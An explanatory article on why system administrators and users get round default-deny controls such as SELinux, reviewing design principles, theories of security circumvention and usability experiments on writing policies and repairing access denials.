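# How and Why Administrators and Users Get Round SELinux and Other Default-Deny Controls

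## Default-deny controls and the ways people get round them

A default-deny control is a security mechanism that refuses every action nobody has explicitly permitted. A default-allow control permits everything except what someone has explicitly forbidden, as an antivirus program does when it blocks the viruses it knows. Default-deny controls are common in computing. Firewalls drop network traffic that no rule allows, some phones run only approved apps, and SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), a part of the Linux operating system, confines each program to the files and connections its rules list. Administrators and users often get round these controls by switching them off, permitting far more than a task needs, or doing the work where they don't apply.

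The argument for denying access by default is that mistakes in the rules are easier to notice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for secure systems and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. The people who write the rules for any large system will overlook something. Under default-deny, an oversight tends to cause a refusal that somebody soon notices, whereas under default-allow it gives unintended access, which can go unnoticed in normal use because nothing appears to be broken. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

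If oversights show up as refusals, however, they may block people who have every right to do what they are trying to do. A refusal of an action that someone legitimately needs to take is a false denial. False denials are a natural starting point for circumvention, which means any act by which a person subject to a control defeats its purpose, usually to get work done.

### Who may change the rules

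Whether a control denies access by default is separate from who may change its rules. Ordinary Linux file permissions are discretionary, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as meaning that an object's owner decides who can access it and how. Under mandatory access control (MAC), a central authority makes those decisions and the owner cannot change them. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* entry gives the example of military secrecy, where someone who holds a top-secret document can neither decide who has clearance to read it nor downgrade it to secret.

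SELinux is both mandatory and default-deny. Neither a file's owner nor a program running on the owner's behalf can waive SELinux's rules for that file, but the machine's administrator can normally change the rules or turn SELinux off. Organisations can write policies that confine administrators too, although the standard policy mainly confines a targeted set of programs.

Those programs are mostly services that accept requests from strangers. Anyone who can reach a public web server, the program that sends out web pages, can send it malformed requests meant to exploit a flaw and take it over. Ordinary permissions then protect only the files that the web server's own account could not open. *Getting started with SELinux*, from the Linux vendor Red Hat, says that with SELinux, an attacker who hijacks Apache, a widely used web server, still cannot read users' home directories, the machine's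 temporary files or the database's files unless a SELinux rule specifically allows it.

### A web server and a new directory

SELinux labels every file and every process (running program). The most important part of the label is a short name called the type. Apache runs with the type `httpd_t`, and the pages in its usual directory have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A policy rule lets processes of the first type read files of the second.

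Suppose an administrator wants to keep a website in a new directory, `/srv/myweb`, an example from Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials*. She creates the directory, adds the pages, sets ordinary permissions that let the web server read them, and configures Apache to look there. She doesn't think about SELinux labels, so the new directory takes the type of its parent, `/srv`, which is the generic `var_t`.

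A visitor now requests a page. Linux checks the ordinary permissions first, and they allow the access. If they had refused it, Linux would not have consulted SELinux. SELinux then looks for a rule that lets a process of type `httpd_t` read a file of type `var_t`, finds none, and refuses. It also logs the action it denied, the name and ID of the process, and the labels of both the process and the file.

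The visitor's browser shows only the word "Forbidden" and a line about not having permission to access the file. Red Hat acknowledges in its *Troubleshooting* chapter for an earlier release that on a machine without a graphical desktop it is "less obvious" that SELinux is responsible. Because the message mentions permission, the administrator will probably check the file permissions and find them correct. The log may not help either, because some policy rules suppress the entries for particular denials.

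One change can also lead to more than one refusal. The worked example in Red Hat's *Configuring SELinux for applications and services with non-standard configurations* moves the site to a new directory and has Apache listen on an unusual port (the numbered channel on which a server accepts connections). SELinux refuses the port, so Apache does not start. Once the administrator has registered the port, Apache starts, but every request for a page fails because of the labels.

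Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* says that denials are signs of misconfiguration in most cases. That is true here, because `/srv/myweb` holds web pages and its label does not identify them as such. To the administrator, it is still a false denial, because the web server had a legitimate need for those files and she had already granted access in the only way she knew.

### What the administrator can do about it

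The narrowest repair is to correct the label. The administrator registers `/srv/myweb` and everything under it as web content, then applies the new label to the files already there. SELinux stays in enforcing mode, which blocks whatever its policy does not permit. An attacker who hijacked Apache could now read the files in `/srv/myweb`, which Apache has to read anyway, but would gain nothing else from the change. Correcting the label is not circumvention, and Red Hat recommends checking the labels before trying anything broader.

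She could instead add a rule to the policy. The utility audit2allow reads the denials in the log and generates rules that might have let the same actions succeed. Here it would produce a rule letting `httpd_t` read `var_t`. But SELinux also gives `var_t` to other directories under `/srv` and to new ones under `/var`, so the rule would let `httpd_t` read every file with that label, present or future, that ordinary permissions also let it read. This is an over-grant, a fix for a false denial that permits more than the denied action required. Srivastava and Walsh, in the manual page *audit2allow* (2010), caution against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the utility recommends, and say that defining a narrower type is often better.

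Generated rules are also risky because the log records what a program tried to do but not whether it should have. Red Hat points out that an application requesting major privileges may already be under an attacker's control. Turning its denials into rules would then authorise the attack.

Sometimes a new rule is the right answer. A new version of the database PostgreSQL, for instance, may do something the policy's writers did not foresee. Red Hat tells administrators to build a custom rule with audit2allow when the policy lacks one for a working application, but in the next part of the same chapter it tells them to use only rules that Red Hat supplies, because its production support does not cover custom ones. Red Hat also ships ready-made switches for common needs, but these can be broad as well. NFS network drives all get the same label by default, so the switch that lets Apache use one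 of them also lets it use all the others.

A broader response is to put only the web server into log-only mode, which SELinux calls permissive. SELinux still checks the web server's actions and records what it would have blocked, but allows them. The sample log in Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* contains both a denial and a field showing that the access succeeded. An attacker who takes over Apache is then restricted only by the ordinary permissions, but the database and other services stay confined. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, from an older guide, explains that this option was once missing, and that administrators sometimes put the whole machine into log-only mode to troubleshoot a problem.

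Administrators can still put the whole machine into log-only mode, which removes SELinux's protection from every service, including those the policy wasn't blocking. SELinux continues to log denials, but according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, it reports only the first of a series of identical ones. Red Hat advises against running production systems in this mode, but suggests switching to it as a diagnostic step when other checks have found nothing. The administrator switches to log-only mode and repeats the action that failed. If it fails again, SELinux was not the cause. If it succeeds, she has found the cause and the website works, so she may forget, or not bother, to switch back. One way of making the change lasts only until the next restart, but the other, editing a configuration file, lasts until someone reverses it.

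Disabling SELinux goes furthest. The system then loads no SELinux policy, so it neither enforces the rules nor logs what they would have blocked. Red Hat reserves this for specific cases, such as performance-sensitive systems where weaker security is acceptable.

Disabling also stops the labelling of files, and this makes the decision hard to reverse. Every file created while SELinux is off has no label. SELinux decides by comparing labels, so a machine that went straight back to enforcing mode could refuse programs the files they depend on. If the unlabelled files include some that the system needs early in its start-up, the machine may not start at all. Red Hat's procedure for returning therefore has several stages. The administrator starts the machine in log-only mode, looks through the denials, schedules a relabelling of the file system, restarts, and moves to enforcing mode once no denials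 remain. Leaving took one setting and one restart. The stock of unlabelled files also grows for as long as SELinux stays off, so the return probably gets harder with delay. (Log-only mode is gentler in this respect. Labelling continues, although some files may end up with the wrong label.)

### Four kinds of circumvention

Most of these responses have counterparts in other default-deny controls, so names for them are useful. Switching off means ending enforcement for all or part of the system. It includes both disabling the control and putting it in log-only mode, because in either state it no longer blocks anything. Measuring how often administrators do this requires counts of real machines.

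Over-granting leaves the control in force but widens what it permits. The generated rule for `var_t` is one case. Another is running a custom application in a category that SELinux leaves unconfined, which Red Hat's documentation gives as an alternative to writing a policy for the application when the system is in enforcing mode. Over-granting violates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, under which every program should have only the privileges its job requires. It is also hard to see from outside, because a machine with an over-broad rule still reports that it is in enforcing mode, as does a machine with one service in log-only mode.

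Someone using a workaround leaves the control and its rules unchanged but avoids them in practice. Suppose a website has to show figures from a file that the policy stops the web server from reading. The administrator could copy the file into the web directory, where the copy gets the label used for web pages. SELinux still enforces every rule, but a hijacked web server can now read the figures.

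The remaining kind is the use of a sanctioned override for routine work. Designers include overrides, which let people proceed past a refusal, because they expect some refusals to be wrong or some situations to be urgent. Shop staff use one routinely if they leave by the emergency exit every evening because it is nearer the car park. The closest equivalent in SELinux is log-only mode for a single service, which Red Hat offers for debugging a specific problem. If a web server is still in that mode a year later, the override has become routine and is also a case of switching off. The kinds overlap, and the best name depends on what the person did with the setting and for how long.

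An administrator can circumvent a control even when she has full authority to change it. She often breaks no rule by doing so, but the definition depends on the purpose of the control. The purpose of confining a web server is to limit what an attacker can do with it, and lifting the confinement gives the attacker the same freedom whether or not she had the authority to lift it.

### Good intentions and unacceptable controls

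The administrator in the example need not be careless or malicious. Blythe, Koppel and Smith (2013) argue in *Circumvention of Security* that good people trying to get their jobs done also break security rules, contrary to the conventional view that only bad people do. This is a claim about motive, and it leaves open how often circumvention happens or how much damage follows. Motive matters when choosing a remedy. Stricter enforcement is the obvious answer if the people who get round a control are mostly malicious, but if they are mostly trying to finish their work, it may add to the false denials that lead them to circumvent the control.

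Saltzer and Schroeder recognized part of this in 1975. The last of their eight principles is psychological acceptability, which requires an interface easy enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They added that users make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches their picture of what needs protecting, and that users who have to translate this picture into a radically different language will make errors.

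The web server is a fair test of that prediction. The administrator thinks of the rule as letting Apache read the files in `/srv/myweb`. In SELinux, the rule is that processes of type `httpd_t` may read files of type `httpd_sys_content_t`, and she has to know that the directory lacks this type. The designers used labels because one file can have several valid path names, and a label identifies it whichever name a program uses. That choice makes more work for the person who moves a website. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that provisions for changing permissions were at least as important as the initial permissions, and here a change caused the trouble. To relabel the directory, she has to translate her rule into SELinux's terms correctly. There are several competing explanations for why people choose a broader fix, but switching SELinux to log-only mode or disabling it at least requires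 no translation, and an administrator who has never heard of types can do either and see the page load.

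## Theories of why people get round security rules

According to most theories, people get round a security rule because following it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. A rival explanation is that they don't understand the risk, or that nobody makes them comply. Researchers developed most of these theories by studying passwords and office policies, so applying them to an administrator with a broken website takes some inference.

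### Stricter rules and the vicious circle

Security departments in the 1990s tended to blame weak passwords on careless users. Adams and Sasse (1999) challenged this view in *Users Are Not the Enemy*. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and held 30 interviews at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month.

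Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. A rule requires more than people can manage, such as memorising new passwords for several systems every month. People write the passwords down, and having got round one rule, they respect the other rules less. The security department notices, concludes that users are careless, and brings in stricter rules that take even more effort to follow.

Staff at both companies objected to password rules that didn't fit how they worked. The technology company insisted on individual passwords even for group work, and its staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm used group passwords for personal information such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected them. Laziness doesn't easily explain these objections, since the construction staff were objecting to the laxer rule.

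The theory would be weaker if tightening a rule did not lead to more circumvention, or if people broke rules that suited their work as often as rules that didn't. Adams and Sasse could not check the effect of tightening directly, because they asked people about their habits and did not observe them before and after a rule changed.

### A limited supply of effort

The vicious circle depends on effort adding up from one rule to the next. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) built a theory around this in *The Compliance Budget*, after interviewing 17 employees of two companies about why they did or did not comply. A compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into following security rules before they stop complying. They argue that organisations should manage this budget as carefully as money, because once employees have used it up, further rules may add little security.

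*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the theory, lists mental effort, delays, having to restart interrupted work and the risk of sanctions as burdens of security rules, and adds that the burden a user perceives matters more than the burden anyone could measure. An administrator might relabel a directory on Monday but, after a week of expired passwords and access requests, switch SELinux off on Friday when the same repair is needed. This differs from habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a repeated warning, because the administrator has noticed that SELinux denied access and has decided that she has done enough.

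The theory therefore predicts that the order of demands matters. If people handled the tenth request of the week just as they handled the first, that would be evidence against it. Researchers also need to measure the budget separately from compliance, because if the only sign that someone has run out is that she stopped complying, the theory fits whatever she does.

### When ignoring advice is rational

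A budget can run out even if every rule is worth following. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that much of the security advice given to ordinary internet users isn't worth following. Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and some advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. The benefit of following the advice for a year is Δp × H on average. Herley's condition is that the cost of following it must be smaller than that:

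cost < Δp × H

It is hard for security advice to save more time than it takes when victims are rare, because everyone has to follow it and only a few would have been harmed. Herley imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes a year per user, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take each user less than a second a day to save time overall.

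He then applies the condition to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimates that 0.37% of users fell for it each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss.

Users also bear only part of the financial loss. Herley notes that American rules capped a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if she reported it within two days, and that major banks promised to refund everything. A user who ignores security advice therefore saves her own time while putting mostly the bank's money at risk.

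Herley treats users' rejection of advice as evidence that they have judged its burden correctly, but people who ignored all advice without thinking would behave in much the same way. He does separate the two by predicting that advice with a compelling trade-off should have a real chance of adoption. If people rejected effective advice that takes little effort as readily as the rest, that would count against his theory. However, the prediction covers only burdens and benefits that users care about, which leaves some room to explain failures away.

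Default-deny controls also differ from advice, which a user can ignore by doing nothing. An administrator whose website SELinux has blocked has to choose between a careful repair and a quick one.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Properly fixing a false denial takes an administrator two hours, which costs 100 at 50 an hour, while switching the control off takes almost no time. The control averts a 0.5% yearly chance of a 200,000 loss, so it is worth 1,000 a year on average. The administrator would bear 1% of such a loss, perhaps as extra work or damage to her reputation, so the control is worth 10 a year to her.

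Suppose there is one false denial a year. The organisation should keep the control, because it gets 1,000 of protection for 100 of work. The administrator would do 100 of work to protect herself from an average loss of 10, so she disables it. Herley's point about who bears the loss explains this case, since the administrator is in the same position as the bank customer. This assumes that the two hours come out of time she needs for something else. If her employer set those hours aside and judged her on the repair, most of the conflict would disappear.

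Suppose there are twelve such denials a year. Proper fixes cost 1,200 and the control still saves only 1,000, so the organisation gains 200 by disabling it. Herley's main argument is that a precaution can, as here, cost more than the harm it prevents. Above ten denials a year, the break-even point, an administrator who disables the control is doing what her employer would want if it had the same figures.

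Disabling the control entirely may still not be the best choice. Suppose all twelve denials come from the web server, and confining it provides 600 of the 1,000 in protection. Putting only that service in log-only mode still saves 1,200 of work but gives up only 600 of protection. The net gain is 600, compared with 200 from disabling the control.

The compliance budget, unlike the arithmetic, explains why an administrator might repair four denials and disable the control at the fifth. She probably started with some willingness to do the work for the organisation's sake, and used it up. If she had thought only of her own 10, she would not have repaired even the first denial.

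### Substitutes that staff build themselves

The administrator in the example either repairs denials or gives up protection, but people who abandon a rule may protect the same thing in another way. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company and found many who had done this. They call these home-made measures shadow security, after shadow IT, the use of unapproved technology for work.

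All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But following the prescribed procedure slowed 47 of them down, and security mechanisms had blocked the main task of 53. Thirteen described employees using colleagues' accounts because official access took too long. In one case, a new team member got his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

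The employees' own measures usually served part of the rule's purpose. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used, but protected the written copy in some way. Another, who had no encrypted memory stick, moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such measures can create a false sense of security, because employees may not understand the risks. Someone who finds that memory stick, for example, may be able to recover the deleted files.

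An administrator practises shadow security if she disables SELinux but tightens the firewall and moves the customer database to another machine. The theory predicts that people who get round a control will often take precautions of their own, and will drop them once the official method is quick enough.

The interviews give only a rough idea of how common this is. The company advertised the study in its newsletter, its chief information security officer encouraged people to take part, and the researchers interviewed the first 120 who responded. Those volunteers may have cared more about security than their colleagues, or had more complaints about it. The researchers also counted only the people who mentioned a practice, so they may have missed others who did the same.

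### Rules that don't match beliefs or reality

Kirlappos and colleagues also found that eight employees thought the company ignored the security concerns they reported. When a company ignores complaints, the people who write the rules may not learn how the rules work in practice. *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) models this gap with three parts: what someone believes users can or should be able to do, how the computer system represents the rules, and what users can actually do. The model is adapted from a triangle that Ogden and Richards used in the 1920s to relate thoughts, words and things. A mismorphism is a failure to preserve some important property between one part and another. For example, the administrator of the blocked website believes that Apache may read the new directory, but the SELinux configuration does not allow it.

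People who set rules can make this kind of mistake about security itself. They expect a stricter rule to increase security, but it may reduce it. In the shorter version of the paper, Smith and colleagues describe a university that required passwords people found hard to remember. Many users then relied on resetting them through security questions whose answers were easy to guess.

Loosening one security rule can also reduce violations of another. A security officer at a pharmaceutical company worried that executives were sharing their work passwords with assistants. Although reusing a password is normally bad practice, he made the executives use the same password for their salary and benefit records, and sharing went down.

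Smith and colleagues drew on 296 examples from 285 sources, including interviews, observations and published work. They say many of the usual worries about confirmation bias don't apply because they were developing a typology, not testing a hypothesis. That is reasonable for a list of the ways rules go wrong. It is weaker support for their further claim that mismorphisms are central to circumvention, because a collection of failures can't show how often people comply despite the same mismatches.

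The model is also too broad, since almost any complaint about a rule describes a mismatch between belief and reality. A clear counterexample would be someone who understands a control, agrees that it works as intended, and gets round it anyway. The administrator in the worked example could be one when she faces one denial a year. She may know that the control is worth 1,000 to the organisation but disable it because she receives only 10 of that benefit.

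Mismorphism fits the case with twelve denials better, because whoever required the control may have expected only one denial. *Usable Security vs. Workflow Realities* (Blythe, Kothari and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case of an unforeseen burden. A government establishment took so long to approve new accounts with network access that most summer interns would have left before getting one. Some of their tasks needed a network, so the interns used unencrypted wi-fi from nearby coffee shops and other businesses.

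### Drift towards the boundary of safe practice

A shortcut that someone took once, under pressure, can become the normal way of working. In the 1990s the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this by describing work as having three limits. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the safety limit, which is hard to see until someone has crossed it.

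The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process when she studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles had come back safely, and the people responsible gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

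In the worked example, experience is a poor guide to the risk. If disabling the control adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a large loss, the administrator has about a 95% chance of going ten years without one. Each year without such a loss will look like evidence that the control was unnecessary, although the expected loss is still 1,000 a year.

People also teach each other shortcuts. Koppel, Kothari and colleagues (2016) write in *Beyond Pleading With or Restricting Users to Achieve Cyber Security Goals* that new staff learn circumvention as part of their job orientation, and that managers often reward it because it may raise productivity. Their short position paper gives no figures for how often this happens. One employee in the shadow security interviews described being taught a trick for getting blocked documents through the company's filter.

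If drift is the cause, circumvention should grow slowly, spread between colleagues, and fall for a while after an accident. Twenty-one of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said past security incidents had affected how they saw the need for security, which fits the third prediction. Drift does not explain why an administrator would disable SELinux on the day she installs the system, because her practice has not changed over time.

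### Lack of knowledge or discipline

Adams and Sasse are best known for defending users, but they also found that many users knew very little about security. One employee thought his wife's maiden name, or something similar, would make a safe password, and many did not understand how attackers crack passwords. Adams and Sasse place inadequate knowledge "at the root" of insecure behaviour. At the construction firm, where threats were evident, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. These findings partly support the rival account, but Adams and Sasse blame the security departments. Those departments told users as little as possible because they believed secrecy made the system safer.

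Even trained people may get access rules wrong, though the evidence here is only an anecdote. Smith and colleagues repeat a security veteran's story about asking a room full of experienced Unix administrators to design file permissions for a fairly simple organisation. Each administrator quickly produced a scheme, but all the schemes were wrong.

Deterrence theory, which security researchers took from criminology, holds that people break rules less often when punishment is more likely or more severe. *Security Circumvention* (Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri, 2018) models this mathematically. In the model, w is the user's benefit from getting round a control, and p combines the expected penalty, the effort of learning how to do it, and the moral discomfort of harming the organisation. The user gets round the control if w is greater than p.

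Enforcement, at level y, lowers this net benefit for everyone. Training, at level x, leaves the average alone but brings people's estimates closer to it. The share of users who circumvent is

s = 1/2 + (1 + x)(c − y) / 2α

where c is the average net benefit without enforcement and α reflects how widely users differ. Dey and colleagues illustrate the model with c = −1/3 and α = 2. With no training or enforcement, about 42% of users circumvent. Setting x to 1 on its own reduces this to 33%, and so does setting y to 1/3 on its own. Doing both reduces it to 17%, a larger drop than the two separate effects added together. If training and enforcement are both expensive enough, the organisation does best to drop the control.

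Dey and colleagues derive this result from their model and do not test it on data. It depends on c being negative, meaning that the average user would lose by circumventing. They argue that a control most users would want to get round has little value anyway. But in the worked example, with one denial a year, the administrator gains 90 by disabling a control that is worth keeping. If most administrators were in her position, accurate training would make more of them disable it, unless penalties were large enough to change the average.

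Penalties could work, but they would have to be large. If the organisation caught 5% of administrators who disabled the control, the penalty would have to exceed 1,800 to outweigh an administrator's gain of 90. With twelve denials a year, her gain is 1,190, so the penalty would have to exceed 23,800. If that penalty deterred her, she would do 1,200 worth of work to save the organisation 1,000. Kirlappos and colleagues also object that monitoring is expensive, and that where most people break the rules there are too many to discipline.

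According to neutralisation theory, people who generally accept a rule can still break it by using justifications that make the offence feel acceptable. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed this in the 1950s to explain delinquency. Delinquents may deny that they were responsible or that anyone was hurt, for example, or appeal to a higher loyalty. Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance later applied the idea to workplace security. In their survey, employees who accepted such justifications were more likely to say they would break a policy. Once the analysis accounted for the justifications, the threat of formal sanctions made no clear difference. The survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

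Neutralisation is a problem for the effort theories because so much of their evidence consists of people explaining why they broke a rule. In *Comply or die is dead*, Kirlappos and colleagues analyse the reasons that 126 employees gave and identify a perceived conflict between security and productive work. An employee who says "I had to get the job done" might be describing a real obstacle or appealing to a higher loyalty. Kirlappos and colleagues observed that most of the employees they quote on burdensome rules seemed to know their approach was insecure and offered reasons to legitimise it.

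### Where the predictions differ

Making the proper fix easier could help show whether its difficulty is a real obstacle or an excuse. Suppose a new tool cuts the fix from two hours to ten minutes and nothing else changes. The effort theories predict less circumvention. If people mainly lack discipline, they should carry on much as before, perhaps with another justification. In the worked example, the fix would now cost about 8, so the administrator would repair a single denial to avoid an average loss of 10. Twelve fixes would cost her 100, so she would still disable the control, although the organisation would now gain 900 by keeping it.

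Training is a less clear test because it can change both how quickly an administrator makes the repair and how well she understands the risk. Teaching her how SELinux labels work makes the repair quicker, so both accounts predict an improvement. If she improves after learning only how much damage a hijacked web server can do, which doesn't speed up the repair, ignorance of the risk was probably part of the cause. Herley would expect that lesson to have little effect unless the administrator had underestimated the harm to herself.

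The theories differ most on penalties. Deterrence theory predicts that tougher enforcement reduces circumvention, while Adams and Sasse's vicious circle suggests that it lowers users' motivation to comply and may increase circumvention. To settle this, researchers would need to inspect the machines rather than count reported violations, since people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they do.

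Changing who pays for a breach would test the incentive explanation. If the administrator had to bear more than 10% of the loss, the control would be worth more than 100 to her, so she would repair a single denial. Any mismatch between the rule and her work would not change, so mismorphism alone does not predict that she would act differently.

If the compliance budget theory is right, a company that introduces a burdensome password rule in March should find its administrators more likely to disable SELinux in April, even though SELinux is no harder to use. Under drift, administrators would instead disable it gradually more often over years without an incident, whether or not the company had added any rules.

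## Experiments on writing policies, repairing denials and answering warnings

An administrator who wants to repair a false denial properly may not know how. Researchers can test this by giving people a control to configure, time to do it and an instruction to keep the system secure, and then inspecting the result. Experiments so far suggest that many willing, technically trained people grant too much access or leave a control unenforced because they can't find the narrower setting, and that better tools prevent most of these mistakes.

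### Writing a policy from scratch

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) compared SELinux with AppArmor and FBAC-LSM. AppArmor is also a mandatory access control system for Linux, but its rules identify files by path instead of by label. FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system, lets users give a program ready-made bundles of permissions, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and fill in details such as where it may save downloads.

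Thirty-nine people used all three systems, in random order, to confine two programs. One was the Opera web browser, which still had to open web pages, download files and join chat rooms. The other was a Tetris game from an untrusted website, which the researchers had modified to act as a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a useful one. Participants watched videos about each system and then had about an hour to use it. They could ask for help but could not search the internet. Afterwards, participants rated each system's usability, and the researchers tested the machines the participants had configured. The table gives the results for the browser as percentages of the machines counted.

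| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Machines counted | 31 | 38 | 39 |
| No policy | 21 (68%) | 3 (8%) | 4 (10%) |
| Policy not enforced | 3 (10%) | 10 (26%) | 0 |
| Policy enforced | 7 (23%) | 25 (66%) | 35 (90%) |
| Policy enforced and browser runs | 3 (10%) | 14 (37%) | 34 (87%) |
| Policy enforced and chat works | 1 (3%) | 8 (21%) | 19 (49%) |

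Many of the enforced policies stopped the browser from starting. It ran under 43% of the enforced SELinux policies, 56% of the AppArmor ones and 97% of the FBAC-LSM ones, so only about one in ten SELinux users ended up with a browser that was both confined and able to run. Even fewer met all the requirements, which included chat.

The SELinux column leaves out eight participants. Seven of their machines froze at start-up, apparently because rules the participants had written blocked something the system needed, and the eighth crashed for an unclear reason. Counting the seven frozen machines as failures would lower the SELinux success rate from 10% to 8%.

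Thirteen participants created browser policies for SELinux or AppArmor that blocked nothing. SELinux's policy tool puts a new policy in log-only mode so that the user can run the program and collect the rules it needs. The user must then edit a file to enforce the policy, and some participants forgot. AppArmor's tool could also leave a policy in log-only mode, depending on how the user exited. FBAC-LSM enforced new policies unless the user chose otherwise, and nobody left one unenforced. Schreuders and colleagues think many participants didn't know that their policies were inactive. If so, some machines are in log-only mode because of a tool's default rather than anyone's decision to switch the control off.

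The game exposed a weakness in building rules from a program's past behaviour. AppArmor users typically ran the game, then went through a list of what it had done and allowed or denied each action. Some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. On 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines, the game could afterwards read the file that stores users' passwords in scrambled form. Eleven of the 38 had no enforced policy for the game, so at least 17 of the 27 enforced policies (63%) permitted this. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious. Schreuders and colleagues believe that most SELinux users likewise accepted all the rules that audit2allow generated.

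The paper overstates AppArmor's disadvantage. It says that 74% of participants with an enforced AppArmor policy let the game read the password file, compared with 6% for FBAC-LSM. But 74% is the share of all AppArmor machines, including the 11 with nothing enforced, while 6% matches the share for enforced FBAC-LSM policies alone. Among enforced policies, the figures are at least 63% for AppArmor and 6% for FBAC-LSM, which is still a large difference.

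FBAC-LSM's success would be more convincing in an independent test, because its creators designed this study and wrote the bundles that participants used. However, they did not tell participants who had made FBAC-LSM, and they chose tasks that required people to go beyond its suggestions. Ready-made bundles also spread their authors' mistakes. An error in the "Web Browser" bundle let Opera read private data belonging to another browser, Firefox, under at least 34 of the 35 enforced policies.

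The results for SELinux are weaker evidence about professional administrators. The researchers recruited mainly information technology students, along with members of a Linux user group and a security association. On average, participants rated their knowledge of Linux at 3.5 out of 7. The tools are also more than fifteen years old. An existing SELinux policy for the game conflicted with new ones, so the study lost 22 people's data and had only nine people's left to analyse. Writing a policy for a desktop program is also harder than most of the work administrators have to do with SELinux, because vendors supply policies for common services. We therefore can't infer from the 10% success rate how many administrators could relabel a web directory.

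In a newer experiment with a smaller task, reported in *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) paid seven developers about $250 each to restrict a 115-line program with Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program can make to the operating system. All seven had used Seccomp before. Within the hour allowed, six wrote a working default-deny filter, but the number of requests they permitted ranged from 9 to 27.

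Two of the six had permitted too much. They ran the program under a tool that lists every request it makes, then permitted the whole list. One wrote the filter by hand and the other had ChatGPT write it. Their filters allowed 15 requests that the program didn't need, including the one for running other programs, which is especially useful to an attacker. All seven developers said they wanted to permit only what was necessary, so they differed in how well they could work out what that was.

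Some developers also left the filter looser on purpose. Seccomp can restrict the details of a request as well as its type, but only one of the seven did this. Others said such rules would break whenever the program changed, or would add little security. This resembles Herley's reasoning about advice that takes more effort than it saves, but these developers were specialists who had been asked to prioritize security. Seven people are too few to show how common either pattern is.

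### Repairing a denial

Repairing a denial is closer to the problem of the blocked website. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) began by examining the code of five server programs, including Apache and PostgreSQL, to find out what administrators see when a program refuses access. Under default settings, the share of places where a program could refuse access without logging anything ranged from 14.1% to 64.7%, with NFS-Ganesha, a file server, the highest. Most of NFS-Ganesha's silent refusals appear in a more detailed log, but an administrator has to know about that log, turn it on, restart the program and reproduce the problem.

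The messages that did exist often lacked useful details. In PostgreSQL, 64.7% of them omitted the kind of access the program had refused. The missing information was usually available in the same part of the code, so the programmers could easily have included it.

Shen and colleagues built SecLog, a tool that analyses a program's source code and helps the program's developers write better messages about refused access. A good message identifies who was refused, the action they attempted and its target. The team submitted 114 new or improved messages to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of publication.

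To test the messages, the team recruited 32 working professionals and randomly divided them into two groups of 16. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of six problems taken from real cases, three on a file server and three on PostgreSQL. The researchers counted a fix as insecure if it granted more than the problem required. The group with the original messages produced 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts (28%), and the group with SecLog's messages produced one (1%). The first group ran out of time on 18 attempts, and the second on none. Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found insecure fixes in 38.1% of the real cases it examined.

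One of the PostgreSQL problems shows how over-granting happens. A user needed a privilege called REFERENCES, which lets someone create a table linked to an existing one. Participants who saw the original message learned only that permission was denied. Some tried granting other privileges, found that these didn't work, and then granted every privilege on the table. Half of the group ended up with this fix, which also let the user delete data. Nobody who saw SecLog's message over-granted.

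Even when the cause is clear, several fixes may work but differ in what else they permit. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a tool meant to help administrators choose between them. The tool works on a copy of the system, where it switches access checks off and on to find the rule responsible for a refusal. It tries different ways of relaxing that rule and keeps the ones that grant least. It then replays other requests to show what else each change would allow, and the administrator chooses between the remaining options.

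The team tested Multiview on 20 people: 11 professionals and nine graduate students in computer science. Each solved some of five problems with Multiview's report and the rest without it. A security expert judged 22 of the 50 fixes made without the report (44%) to be insecure, compared with one of the 50 made with it (2%).

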